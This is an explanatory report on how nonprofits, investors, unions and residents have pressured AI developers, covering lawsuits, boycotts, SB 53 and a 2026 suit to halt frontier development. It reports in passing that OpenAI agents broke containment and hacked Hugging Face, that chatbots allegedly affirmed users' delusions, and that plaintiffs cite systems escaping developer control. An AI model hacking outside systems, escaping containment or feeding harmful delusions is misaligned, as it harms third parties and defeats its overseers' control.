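# The levers civil society has used against AI developers, and what each has changed

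## What counts as a lever, and how can one tell whether it worked?

Civil society means organisations and organised people outside government and company management. In disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), it includes nonprofits, trade unions, religious investors, authors' and parents' groups, people who live near data centres, and employees who act together without their managers' approval. A lever is a procedure or form of pressure that lets these groups impose a burden or a duty on an AI company, even though they cannot give it orders. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a running list kept by sympathetic researchers, illustrates the range with entries for early 2026 that include a nurses' strike in New York, a consumer boycott of ChatGPT, lawsuits over copyright and residents' campaigns against data centres. Few of the entries concern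 severe harm from the most capable models.

Those models come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division that train the most capable general-purpose AI. Frontier safety practices are what these companies do to prevent severe harm. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and they try to keep it from reaching outside systems during the tests. They guard its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. They report serious incidents, and if tests go badly they may delay or halt training or release. The major developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

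Some levers depend on a court or a public authority. A lawsuit needs a claimant with standing (the right to bring the case), which usually requires that the claimant has suffered an injury. The claimant may seek money or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A group without standing can still complain to a regulator or an attorney general, and in some places residents can put a question on the ballot.

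Investors can act from inside the company by filing a shareholder resolution, a proposal, usually advisory, that all shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. A US securities rule, Rule 14a-8, requires public companies to print qualifying resolutions in their voting papers. Dual-class shares weaken this lever by giving founders more votes per share than other investors. Campaigners can also press a company's customers, support whistleblowers or organise its workers. And they can join the bodies that write harmonised standards, European technical standards that give a company following them a legal presumption of complying with the matching part of EU law.

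### What the law already requires

Two laws now require some safety practices that were previously voluntary. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have over $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.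 The company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also protects whistleblowers.

The EU's AI Act covers more companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its provider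 must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware. Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice or by justifying another adequate method. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

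*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargain in which California trusts AI developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. California law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

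The duty to report incidents is narrow too. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state considered the episode below SB 53's reporting threshold. This may be because three of the statute's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as death or injury, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that demonstrably raises catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so a nonprofit that catches a developer breaking its own framework can alert that office but cannot bring the case itself.

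### Why a company gives way

Outsiders can still apply pressure directly where the law gives them no claim of their own. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) defines private politics as conflict that the parties resolve without relying on lawmaking or the courts. Taken strictly, the term covers boycotts and staff petitions but not lawsuits, regulatory complaints or ballot measures. Shareholder resolutions fall in between, because the pressure comes from private investors but they rely on a federal rule to get their proposal to a shareholder vote.

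Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, break a campaign down into a demand, a promised reward if the company meets it, and a threat of harm if the company refuses. A company that weighs these coolly concedes when conceding costs less than resisting. Let C be the cost of meeting the demand, R the value of the reward, H the harm a full campaign would do and p the chance that such a campaign happens. The company gives way if

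C − R < p × H.

Suppose the change would cost the company $10 million, the campaigners' endorsement is worth $2 million, and a full campaign would cost the company $40 million. The company should concede if it thinks the chance of that campaign is above one in five. This also explains how a group can win one demand and lose another against the same company. Holding back a new model while rivals release theirs may cost a frontier developer far more than rewriting a policy for teenage users, so campaigners would need a larger threat to win that demand.

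A campaign can harm a company's operations or its reputation. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) calls the first "market disruption", in which the campaign interferes with the company's ability to gain or use resources such as sales and capital. The second, "mediated disruption", damages the company's image through third parties, chiefly the press. The civil rights boycotts cut the revenue of Southern businesses and eventually forced them to integrate, but King argues that boycotts now have their greatest influence through reputation. For an AI developer, an injunction, a strike or a refused building permit would disrupt operations, while an open letter would mainly affect its reputation.

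Pressure may also influence companies that activists have not yet targeted. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten companies, from cooperative ones, who offer expertise or legitimacy. In that model, a greater threat from the confrontational activist makes potential targets compete harder to work with the cooperative one. A developer that invites a friendly nonprofit to review its tests may therefore be responding to a hostile group, even if it never mentions that group.

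### What boycotts of other companies achieved

King's study measured this for US boycotts between 1990 and 2005. Research assistants searched five national newspapers and found 133 boycotts of 189 company targets, 177 of which had complete enough data to analyze. King used each company's share price relative to the market over the preceding 239 days to predict its price around the announcement, then compared this prediction with the actual price over two days. On average, the price ended 0.46 percent below the prediction. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between companies, which had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points.

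Continued press coverage did more damage. On each new day of reporting, every earlier article about the boycott was associated with a further fall of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. Boycotts by large organisations attracted follow-up coverage at over ten times the rate of boycotts by informal groups, and a celebrity endorsement nearly quadrupled the rate. Yet none of the boycotters' characteristics that King tested predicted how investors reacted on the first day, while some of the target's did. Large companies lost more, and companies with spare cash or a high place in *Fortune*'s ranking of admired firms lost less.

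A falling share price is not a concession, however. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary, King's 2008 study found that 25 percent of boycotted firms conceded, and that those most likely to concede had already declined in reputation and faced heavy negative coverage. In the 2011 data, the number of newspaper reports also predicted concession, but the fall in share price was no longer statistically significant once King controlled for coverage.

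The 25 percent figure probably overstates how often boycotts succeed. King's data include only campaigns that reached a national newspaper, which leaves out the many that went unnoticed. King also counted a company as conceding if it publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands, whether or not it later kept the promise. Boycotts may also be becoming less effective. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that a target might do better to wait, now that so many companies are under attack from both political sides.

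### Grading the effect

Since a promise and a changed practice are different things, a scale of effects has to keep them apart:

- Grade 0: no visible response.
- Grade 1: words or disclosure, such as a statement, a pledge or a published report.
- Grade 2: a changed product, contract, policy or project.
- Grade 3: a duty that someone outside the company can enforce, such as a court order or a statute.

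Two of King's cases show the difference between grade 1 and grade 2. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King over the television programmes it sponsored, and the company bought newspaper advertisements defending its support for "traditional American values", which is grade 1. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which is grade 2. It also announced plans to raise its spending with minority businesses by 35 percent, which is grade 1 until Toyota spends the money.

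Companies have good reason to respond with statements alone. McDonnell and King describe how boycotted firms use "prosocial claims", statements of commitment to accepted values that dilute an accusation without conceding it or even acknowledging the campaign. But a modest first response can also lead to farther-reaching reforms. Kellogg Insight reports on a study of 300 large US companies between 1993 and 2009, which found that this was most likely to happen at the firms activists targeted most often.

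Safety frameworks have moved up the scale in this way. A framework that a company publishes voluntarily is grade 1, and it reaches grade 2 if the company changes its testing to fit. SB 53 allows the attorney general to seek penalties when a large developer breaks its own framework, which is grade 3. The move is only partial, because the developer still writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A high grade also doesn't make a change important. For example, an enforceable duty to file a form may do less for safety than a voluntary decision to hold back a dangerous model.

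### Working out the cause

Attribution means judging how far a lever, rather than something else happening at the time, caused a change. The easiest check is timing. A decision made before the campaign cannot be its result, and one made days after the campaigners' deadline is stronger evidence that the campaign worked than one made a year later. Still, large companies make decisions every week, and some will come soon after a campaign by chance.

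The company's stated reason for a change is easy to find but may not be true. Managers may deny that pressure moved them, to avoid inviting more, or thank campaigners for a change they had already planned. Internal documents are better evidence because they were not written for the public, but they usually surface only through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries. The last check is whether something else could have caused the change, such as a new law, an accident, a competitor's move or a budget problem. It helps to see whether similar companies that faced no campaign made the same change.

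The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, credits community activism with pauses in data-centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. According to the news reports it cites, the Dutch pause came while rules were still under discussion, and Google decided to rethink a Chilean project because of concerns about water. Residents may well have put the rules and the water on the agenda, but officials and engineers may also have raised these issues on their own. The timing and the stated reasons aren't enough to tell which happened.

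An invented case illustrates the grades. A nonprofit writes to a developer called Halden, asking it to let outside experts test its next model for dangerous biological knowledge. Halden ignores the letter (grade 0). In March the nonprofit persuades two hospital chains to threaten to cancel their contracts, and within a week Halden publishes a statement about its commitment to safety (grade 1). In May Halden delays the model by a month and brings in outside testers (grade 2). If Halden had signed a settlement that the nonprofit could enforce in court, the result would have been grade 3.

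The nonprofit takes credit for both the delay and the testers. The timing fits, and Halden's explanation that the model needed more work proves little. Then two emails come out in a lawsuit. In February, before the hospitals were involved, an engineer had reported a failed safety test and recommended a month's delay. In April, the head of sales had urged management to hire outside testers before the hospitals left. A break-in at a competitor that spring is another possible cause, but neither email mentions it. The campaign probably brought in the testers but probably did not cause the delay. Both changes are grade 2, with strong attribution for the testers and weak attribution for the delay.

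### Why successes are easier to find than failures

Evidence of that quality is rare, and the known cases are not a fair sample. Campaigners publicise their wins because wins help them recruit and raise money, and a company's retreat makes a better news story than an unanswered petition. The Contentious Politics of AI Network, for example, describes the British government's retreat on copyright as a victory for the artists' campaign. If 10 of 100 campaigns succeed, and the press reports every success but only one failure in six, readers will hear of 10 successes and 15 failures and put the success rate at 40 percent instead of 10.

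Successes can also go uncounted when a company gives way in a confidential settlement or changes course without explaining why. A tally of known wins can show that a lever can work, but working out how often it does requires a full list of campaigns, including the quiet and failed ones.

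## What have lawsuits over harm already done changed?

In a damages suit, a claimant asks a court to make a company pay for an injury it has caused. The claimant doesn't need a regulator's help, which makes these suits attractive where officials have been slow to act. People have brought them, or closely related suits, against AI companies over deaths, pirated books, faceprints and air pollution.

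### How a suit puts pressure on a company

The company usually begins with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy if they were. A claimant who survives this stage hasn't proved anything, but can demand the company's documents and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. Lawyers suing AI developers will want safety evaluations, internal messages and records of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). These records can show that managers knew of a danger before release. Unless the judge seals them, they can also help other claimants, regulators and reporters.

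The risk of a large jury verdict also gives developers a reason to settle. If a developer sees a one in ten chance of a $200 million verdict and expects a trial to cost $10 million, settling for anything up to $30 million makes financial sense, even before managers consider how their emails will sound in court. Social media companies facing claims of harm to young users have often settled shortly before trial. Snap and TikTok did so before a trial in January 2026 (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026). YouTube reached a confidential settlement in June, a month before another trial (Patton, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*, 2026).

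The two sides choose the terms of a settlement. Those terms nearly always include money, often secrecy, and sometimes changes to the product. But the claimant's lawyer works for the client, not for the public, and a grieving family may reasonably prefer compensation now to a safer product after years of appeals. A settlement also leaves later courts without a ruling to follow.

### Deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

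In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. She blamed the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, on his long and intimate conversations with the bots. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had just returned to Google in a deal worth $2.7 billion to Character.AI.

Character.AI replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts had consistently thrown out similar claims against other media, including claims over suicides. It also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' words.

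Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed on 21 May 2025. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to a report carried by MTSU (Middle Tennessee State University). She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Legal Newsline reported that Garcia lost her claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but kept Google in the case.

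Conway put off the question of whether chatbots have free-speech protection, though news coverage often presented her decision as a ruling that they have none. MLex reported that she told Character.AI to support its argument with evidence. The law professor Eric Goldman also stressed the words "at this stage", and his *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* described a court visibly uncomfortable with new legal ground. Some civil society groups sided with the company on this point. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech nonprofit FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory".

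No appeal court ruled on the matter, because the parties settled first. A filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed the agreement, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. Garcia had asked for an order changing how the chatbots work, but the public filings did not include the settlement terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether she gave up that demand or won part of it. About a week after the filing, the company and the families' law firm promised to keep working together on youth safety, which is grade 1.

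The central question in lawsuits against OpenAI has been whether ChatGPT is a product. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Under strict product liability, they would have to show that a defect caused his death, but not that OpenAI was careless. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically treated software as a service, which strict product liability doesn't cover. If ChatGPT is a service, families must prove negligence, meaning that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Either way, they must show that the chatbot caused the death of someone who may already have been in distress.

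The Raines also alleged that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to release the model before a Google launch. Their case bears more directly on frontier safety practices than Garcia's does, because the records of that testing become evidence.

Many similar suits followed. On 3 February 2026, a court order brought a first group of them before one San Francisco court (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026), and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Claimants have also sued over harms other than self-harm. In one case, a former tech worker killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on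 him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Google now faces a suit over its Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl, which Common Dreams reported in November (*'Should Terrify All of Us'*, 2026).

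One claimant has already obtained a court order against OpenAI. In April 2026 she told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order is grade 3, but it covered one account for about three weeks, and OpenAI had already suspended that account.

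#### The changes to the chatbots

The companies made the larger changes without a court order. When Garcia sued, Character.AI announced new protections for minors, including a reminder after an hour of use and a model less likely to produce sexual content. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls, and it launched them five weeks later. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

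All of these are grade 2. The evidence for the Raines' influence is mainly timing. OpenAI said it had planned to describe its work on users in crisis later, but recent "heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to write sooner. The suit therefore probably sped up the announcement and perhaps the launch. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have built the controls anyway.

The suits were one of several causes of Character.AI's ban. The company announced it five months after Conway's ruling and ten weeks before the settlement, and cited news reports and questions from regulators. In the preceding seven weeks, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, California had passed a law on them, and two US senators had proposed banning them for minors. Meta was not a defendant in these families' cases, yet in the same months it restricted what its chatbots would discuss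 with teenagers and promised parental controls, after Reuters exposed its internal rules. So public attention could produce such changes without a lawsuit, although the families' suits had drawn much of that attention.

California's SB 243 is the clearest grade 3 effect. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them. Garcia testified for the bill, and her lawsuit gave legislators a concrete example. Attribution to the litigation is moderate because legislators wrote and passed the law.

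OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 is weak evidence that the lawsuits had an effect, even though most of the families' complaints involved that model. OpenAI had first withdrawn it in August 2025, before the Raines sued, and brought it back because users protested.

None of these changes removed the danger. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, almost seven months after the parental controls arrived. His death is the subject of one of the 33 coordinated cases. His father told reporters that the family had never worried about ChatGPT, and parents who see no danger are unlikely to link accounts. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and is seeking a buyer. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré,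 2026) also describes serious revenue problems.

#### Who brought these cases

The families brought the suits, but nonprofits helped find and shape their cases. Garcia's lawyers came from the Social Media Victims Law Center, a private firm, and Tech Justice Law, an advocacy and litigation group that also works on the Raine and Habib cases. Private injury firms normally take a share of any payment and nothing if they lose, so families can sue without savings. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, tells prospective donors in *Policy in Action* that it helped launch suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, and that it hopes they will set precedents. Seeking a precedent can conflict with a client's interest in settling.

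*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the day those four were filed, making some of the same allegations.

### Copyright and the $1.5 billion settlement

Authors have won far more money than the families are known to have received. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using their books to train its Claude models. The court later let them sue on behalf of a class, meaning everyone in the same position.

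In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled against the authors on the question that mattered most to the industry. He held that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. He also held that buying printed books and scanning them was lawful. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use.

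The plaintiffs still had enormous bargaining power. US law allows a jury to award between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. For the roughly 482,000 books in the class, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion, and the higher figure could have bankrupted Anthropic. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion before the trial, which is about $3,110 per book before legal fees, or roughly 2 percent of the maximum.

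Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on 20 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). By then authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books covered by the settlement, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). She rejected objections that the sum was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

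Private class-action firms brought the case and took the financial risk. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, helped work out how authors and publishers would share the payments, but was not a claimant.

The settlement requires Anthropic to pay and to destroy its pirated files. Both duties are enforceable, so they are grade 3, and only the suit plausibly explains them. But the settlement does not require Anthropic to retrain or withdraw any model, and it covers only past conduct. The suit also did not cause the company's switch to lawful copies. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic hired a former Google book-scanning executive in February 2024, six months before the authors sued, and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. Its staff had already grown wary of pirated copies for legal reasons.

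### An older case over faceprints

A nonprofit can sue mainly to change a company's conduct rather than to win money. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview AI for this purpose in Illinois in May 2020, with groups representing survivors of sexual violence, sex workers and Latina women, among others. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from the internet and converted the faces into searchable numerical descriptions, or faceprints. A 2008 Illinois law forbids companies from collecting faceprints without consent and, unusually, lets private parties enforce it.

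Clearview also argued that the First Amendment protected it, but a state judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its database, and a five-year ban on serving any customer in Illinois, including the police. The ACLU's lawyers ran the case with Edelson, a private firm that now represents the Raines.

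The ban is grade 3, and the suit clearly produced it. Its practical effect was smaller, because three weeks before the ACLU sued, Clearview had told a federal court in another case that it was cancelling its private customers' accounts. The ACLU's suit made that reversible promise binding, but police forces outside Illinois kept their access. A separate class action sought money and ended in 2025 with a 23 percent stake in Clearview for the people in its database, who now profit if the company does. European privacy groups took their complaints about Clearview to regulators instead.

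### Gas turbines near Memphis

Training frontier models takes a lot of electricity. xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, installed gas turbines to get it quickly, and ran dozens of them without an air permit at its first data centre, in Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, threatened to sue in June 2025 on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Two weeks later the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their pollution.

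A permit imposes enforceable duties, so this is grade 3, but the threat probably did not lead to the permit. xAI had applied for it in January, and the local chamber of commerce had announced in May that about half the turbines would be removed as grid power arrived.

The dispute then moved a few miles south to Southaven, where 27 turbines power the Colossus 2 data centre. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued over the turbines, arguing that xAI needed permits before building and running them and should have fitted the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The site allegedly emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen, each year (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

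This is a citizen suit rather than a damages claim. The Clean Air Act lets private parties enforce its rules when regulators have not, and a court can order the polluter to comply and pay penalties. Those penalties go to the government, leaving no payout for a private law firm to share, so nonprofits have to litigate the case. Earthjustice, a second environmental law group on the case, represents its clients for free.

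The federal government tried to end the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI, arguing that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over enforcement, including the power to drop a private party's case. On 19 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case but not to dismiss it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Eleven days later she denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP had standing under the Act and rejected the company's argument that its turbines were "mobile sources", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). xAI has also told an appeals court that the US military relies on its Grok model for targeting.

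Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and neither ruling requires the company to do anything about the turbines. The Southaven suit therefore remains at grade 0. A final order could still affect a developer's operations more than any of the settlements, because xAI cannot train or run its models at the site without power.

### Does paying for harm change how companies build models?

Critics of these lawsuits argue that if companies can settle every time, they will treat injuries as an expense and carry on. Anthropic could afford its $1.5 billion settlement, and announced $13 billion in new investment the same month it signed. It kept its models, and the ruling that training is fair use remained in place. The Garcia settlement ended the best-known chatbot case before a jury saw the evidence or an appeals court ruled on the free-speech question.

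Defenders of liability reply that companies act on the payments they expect as well as those they make. Suppose a safeguard would prevent n injuries a year, a share q of such injuries leads to a payment, and the average payment is D. The safeguard saves the company money if its yearly cost K satisfies

K < n × q × D.

If a safeguard would prevent ten injuries, one in five of which would lead to a payment, and the average payment is $5 million, the company should spend up to $10 million on it. Each successful suit can raise the share of injuries that lead to a payment (q) by showing other victims that they can win. It can also raise the average payment (D) by leading them to ask for more. Anthropic's early move to purchased books fits this account, since its staff worried about the law before anyone had sued.

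This incentive falls short of the harm. If each of those ten injuries does $5 million of damage, the total is $50 million, but by the same formula the company has no financial reason to spend more than $10 million to prevent them. Secret settlements can widen the gap, because other victims don't learn what their claims are worth.

Insurance could strengthen the incentive to avoid harm. An insurer that expects to pay for a developer's mistakes has reason to check its practices, and can demand better testing or charge more for cover. So far insurers seem more inclined to avoid the risk. In July 2026, Claims Journal noted growing interest in policies that exclude AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to cover claims. A developer without insurance has more to lose from a mistake, but no insurer checks its work.

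The critics are right about what most of these settlements required, but they overlook what claimants can obtain when they insist. The ACLU got a ban on sales. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to broad limits on how minors use Instagram and Facebook. The state attorneys general who negotiated that agreement could hold out for product changes because they had no client who needed the money.

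Liability is weakest against the severe harms that frontier safety practices exist to prevent. A company can't pay more than it owns, so its owners would lose no more from a disaster costing a trillion dollars than from one just large enough to bankrupt it. For now, the chatbot cases bear on these practices mainly through discovery, which could show how OpenAI tested GPT-4o and who objected. No family or author can claim damages for a catastrophe that has not happened, so plaintiffs in a suit filed in November 2026 ask a court to halt development instead.

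## Can a lawsuit stop the development of more capable models?

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more capable AI. The lead plaintiff, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued with the consumer group Public Citizen, the online child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are not asking for money. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they seek an order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best ones they had when the suit was filed. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems run research into more capable AI on their own.

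People had sued to stop AI development before the November case, but OpenAI went on building models. *OpenAI sued for kickstarting the robot apocalypse* (Ettinger) describes a Florida woman's suit to shut down the company's AI development, partly over the threat of autonomous weapons. *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff's article in Scientific American, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance in Hawaii. The November plaintiffs are in a stronger position. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey, and AI agents had broken into outside computer systems by the time they filed.

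### How the Unfair Competition Law works

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Any one of the three is enough, and the plaintiff doesn't have to be a competitor, despite the law's name.

The word "unlawful" in the UCL lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws. Suppose a garage saves money by pouring used oil down a drain, breaking a pollution law that only the state can enforce. A rival that loses customers to the garage's lower prices can sue under the UCL. A nonprofit might try the same with SB 53, but a court could well decide that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

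A practice can also be "unfair" without breaking any other law. California courts disagree about the test, but one common version weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) points out that the nonprofits rely on both words.

A judge, sitting without a jury, can order a company to stop a practice and to give back money it took, but cannot award damages. That limit matters little to these plaintiffs. The law also applies to anyone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, which helps them because most of what they fear has not happened yet.

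Until 2004, almost anyone could bring a UCL case. After some law firms used the law to pressure small businesses into settlements, voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people and organisations that have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging.

### Spending as an injury

The nonprofits say they suffered a loss because they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the harms each company's models threaten to cause, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

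The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The health insurer Aetna had a policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside its network. The doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members. The court held that diverted staff time can count as lost money or property, but only if the organisation spent it to protect a mission it already had. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

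Public Citizen has campaigned against dangerous products since the 1970s, so it can easily show an existing mission. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more trouble, because it exists to work on AI risk and the companies may argue that it diverted no resources. Each group also has to connect its spending to each defendant, which could be difficult with Meta because the incidents that open the complaint involve OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the case can continue as long as one group has standing.

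The same plaintiffs would probably fail in federal court. In a 2024 case about the abortion pill mifepristone, the US Supreme Court ruled that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to investigate and oppose what it dislikes. California's state courts don't have to follow that rule.

### Which laws have the companies broken?

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

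- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones again;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence (AI far beyond them);
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

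No statute forbids building artificial general intelligence. The hacking claim is the easiest to connect to an existing law, because breaking into a computer is a crime in California. But the statute punishes people who act knowingly, and the companies can reply that no employee intended the break-ins.

The nonprofits seeking to halt frontier AI development are suing under public nuisance law. California defines a nuisance broadly, as anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and considers it public when it affects a considerable number of people. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite both past incidents and the potential for future harm.

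California courts have applied the doctrine to dangerous products before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was poisonous. The ruling depended on the companies' knowledge of the danger, and AI executives have said a great deal about the dangers of their own products. But lead paint had already poisoned children, and the plaintiffs were public authorities who wanted the companies to pay for cleaning it up. The AI plaintiffs are private groups trying to prevent a much larger harm that may never happen.

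### The executives' warnings as evidence

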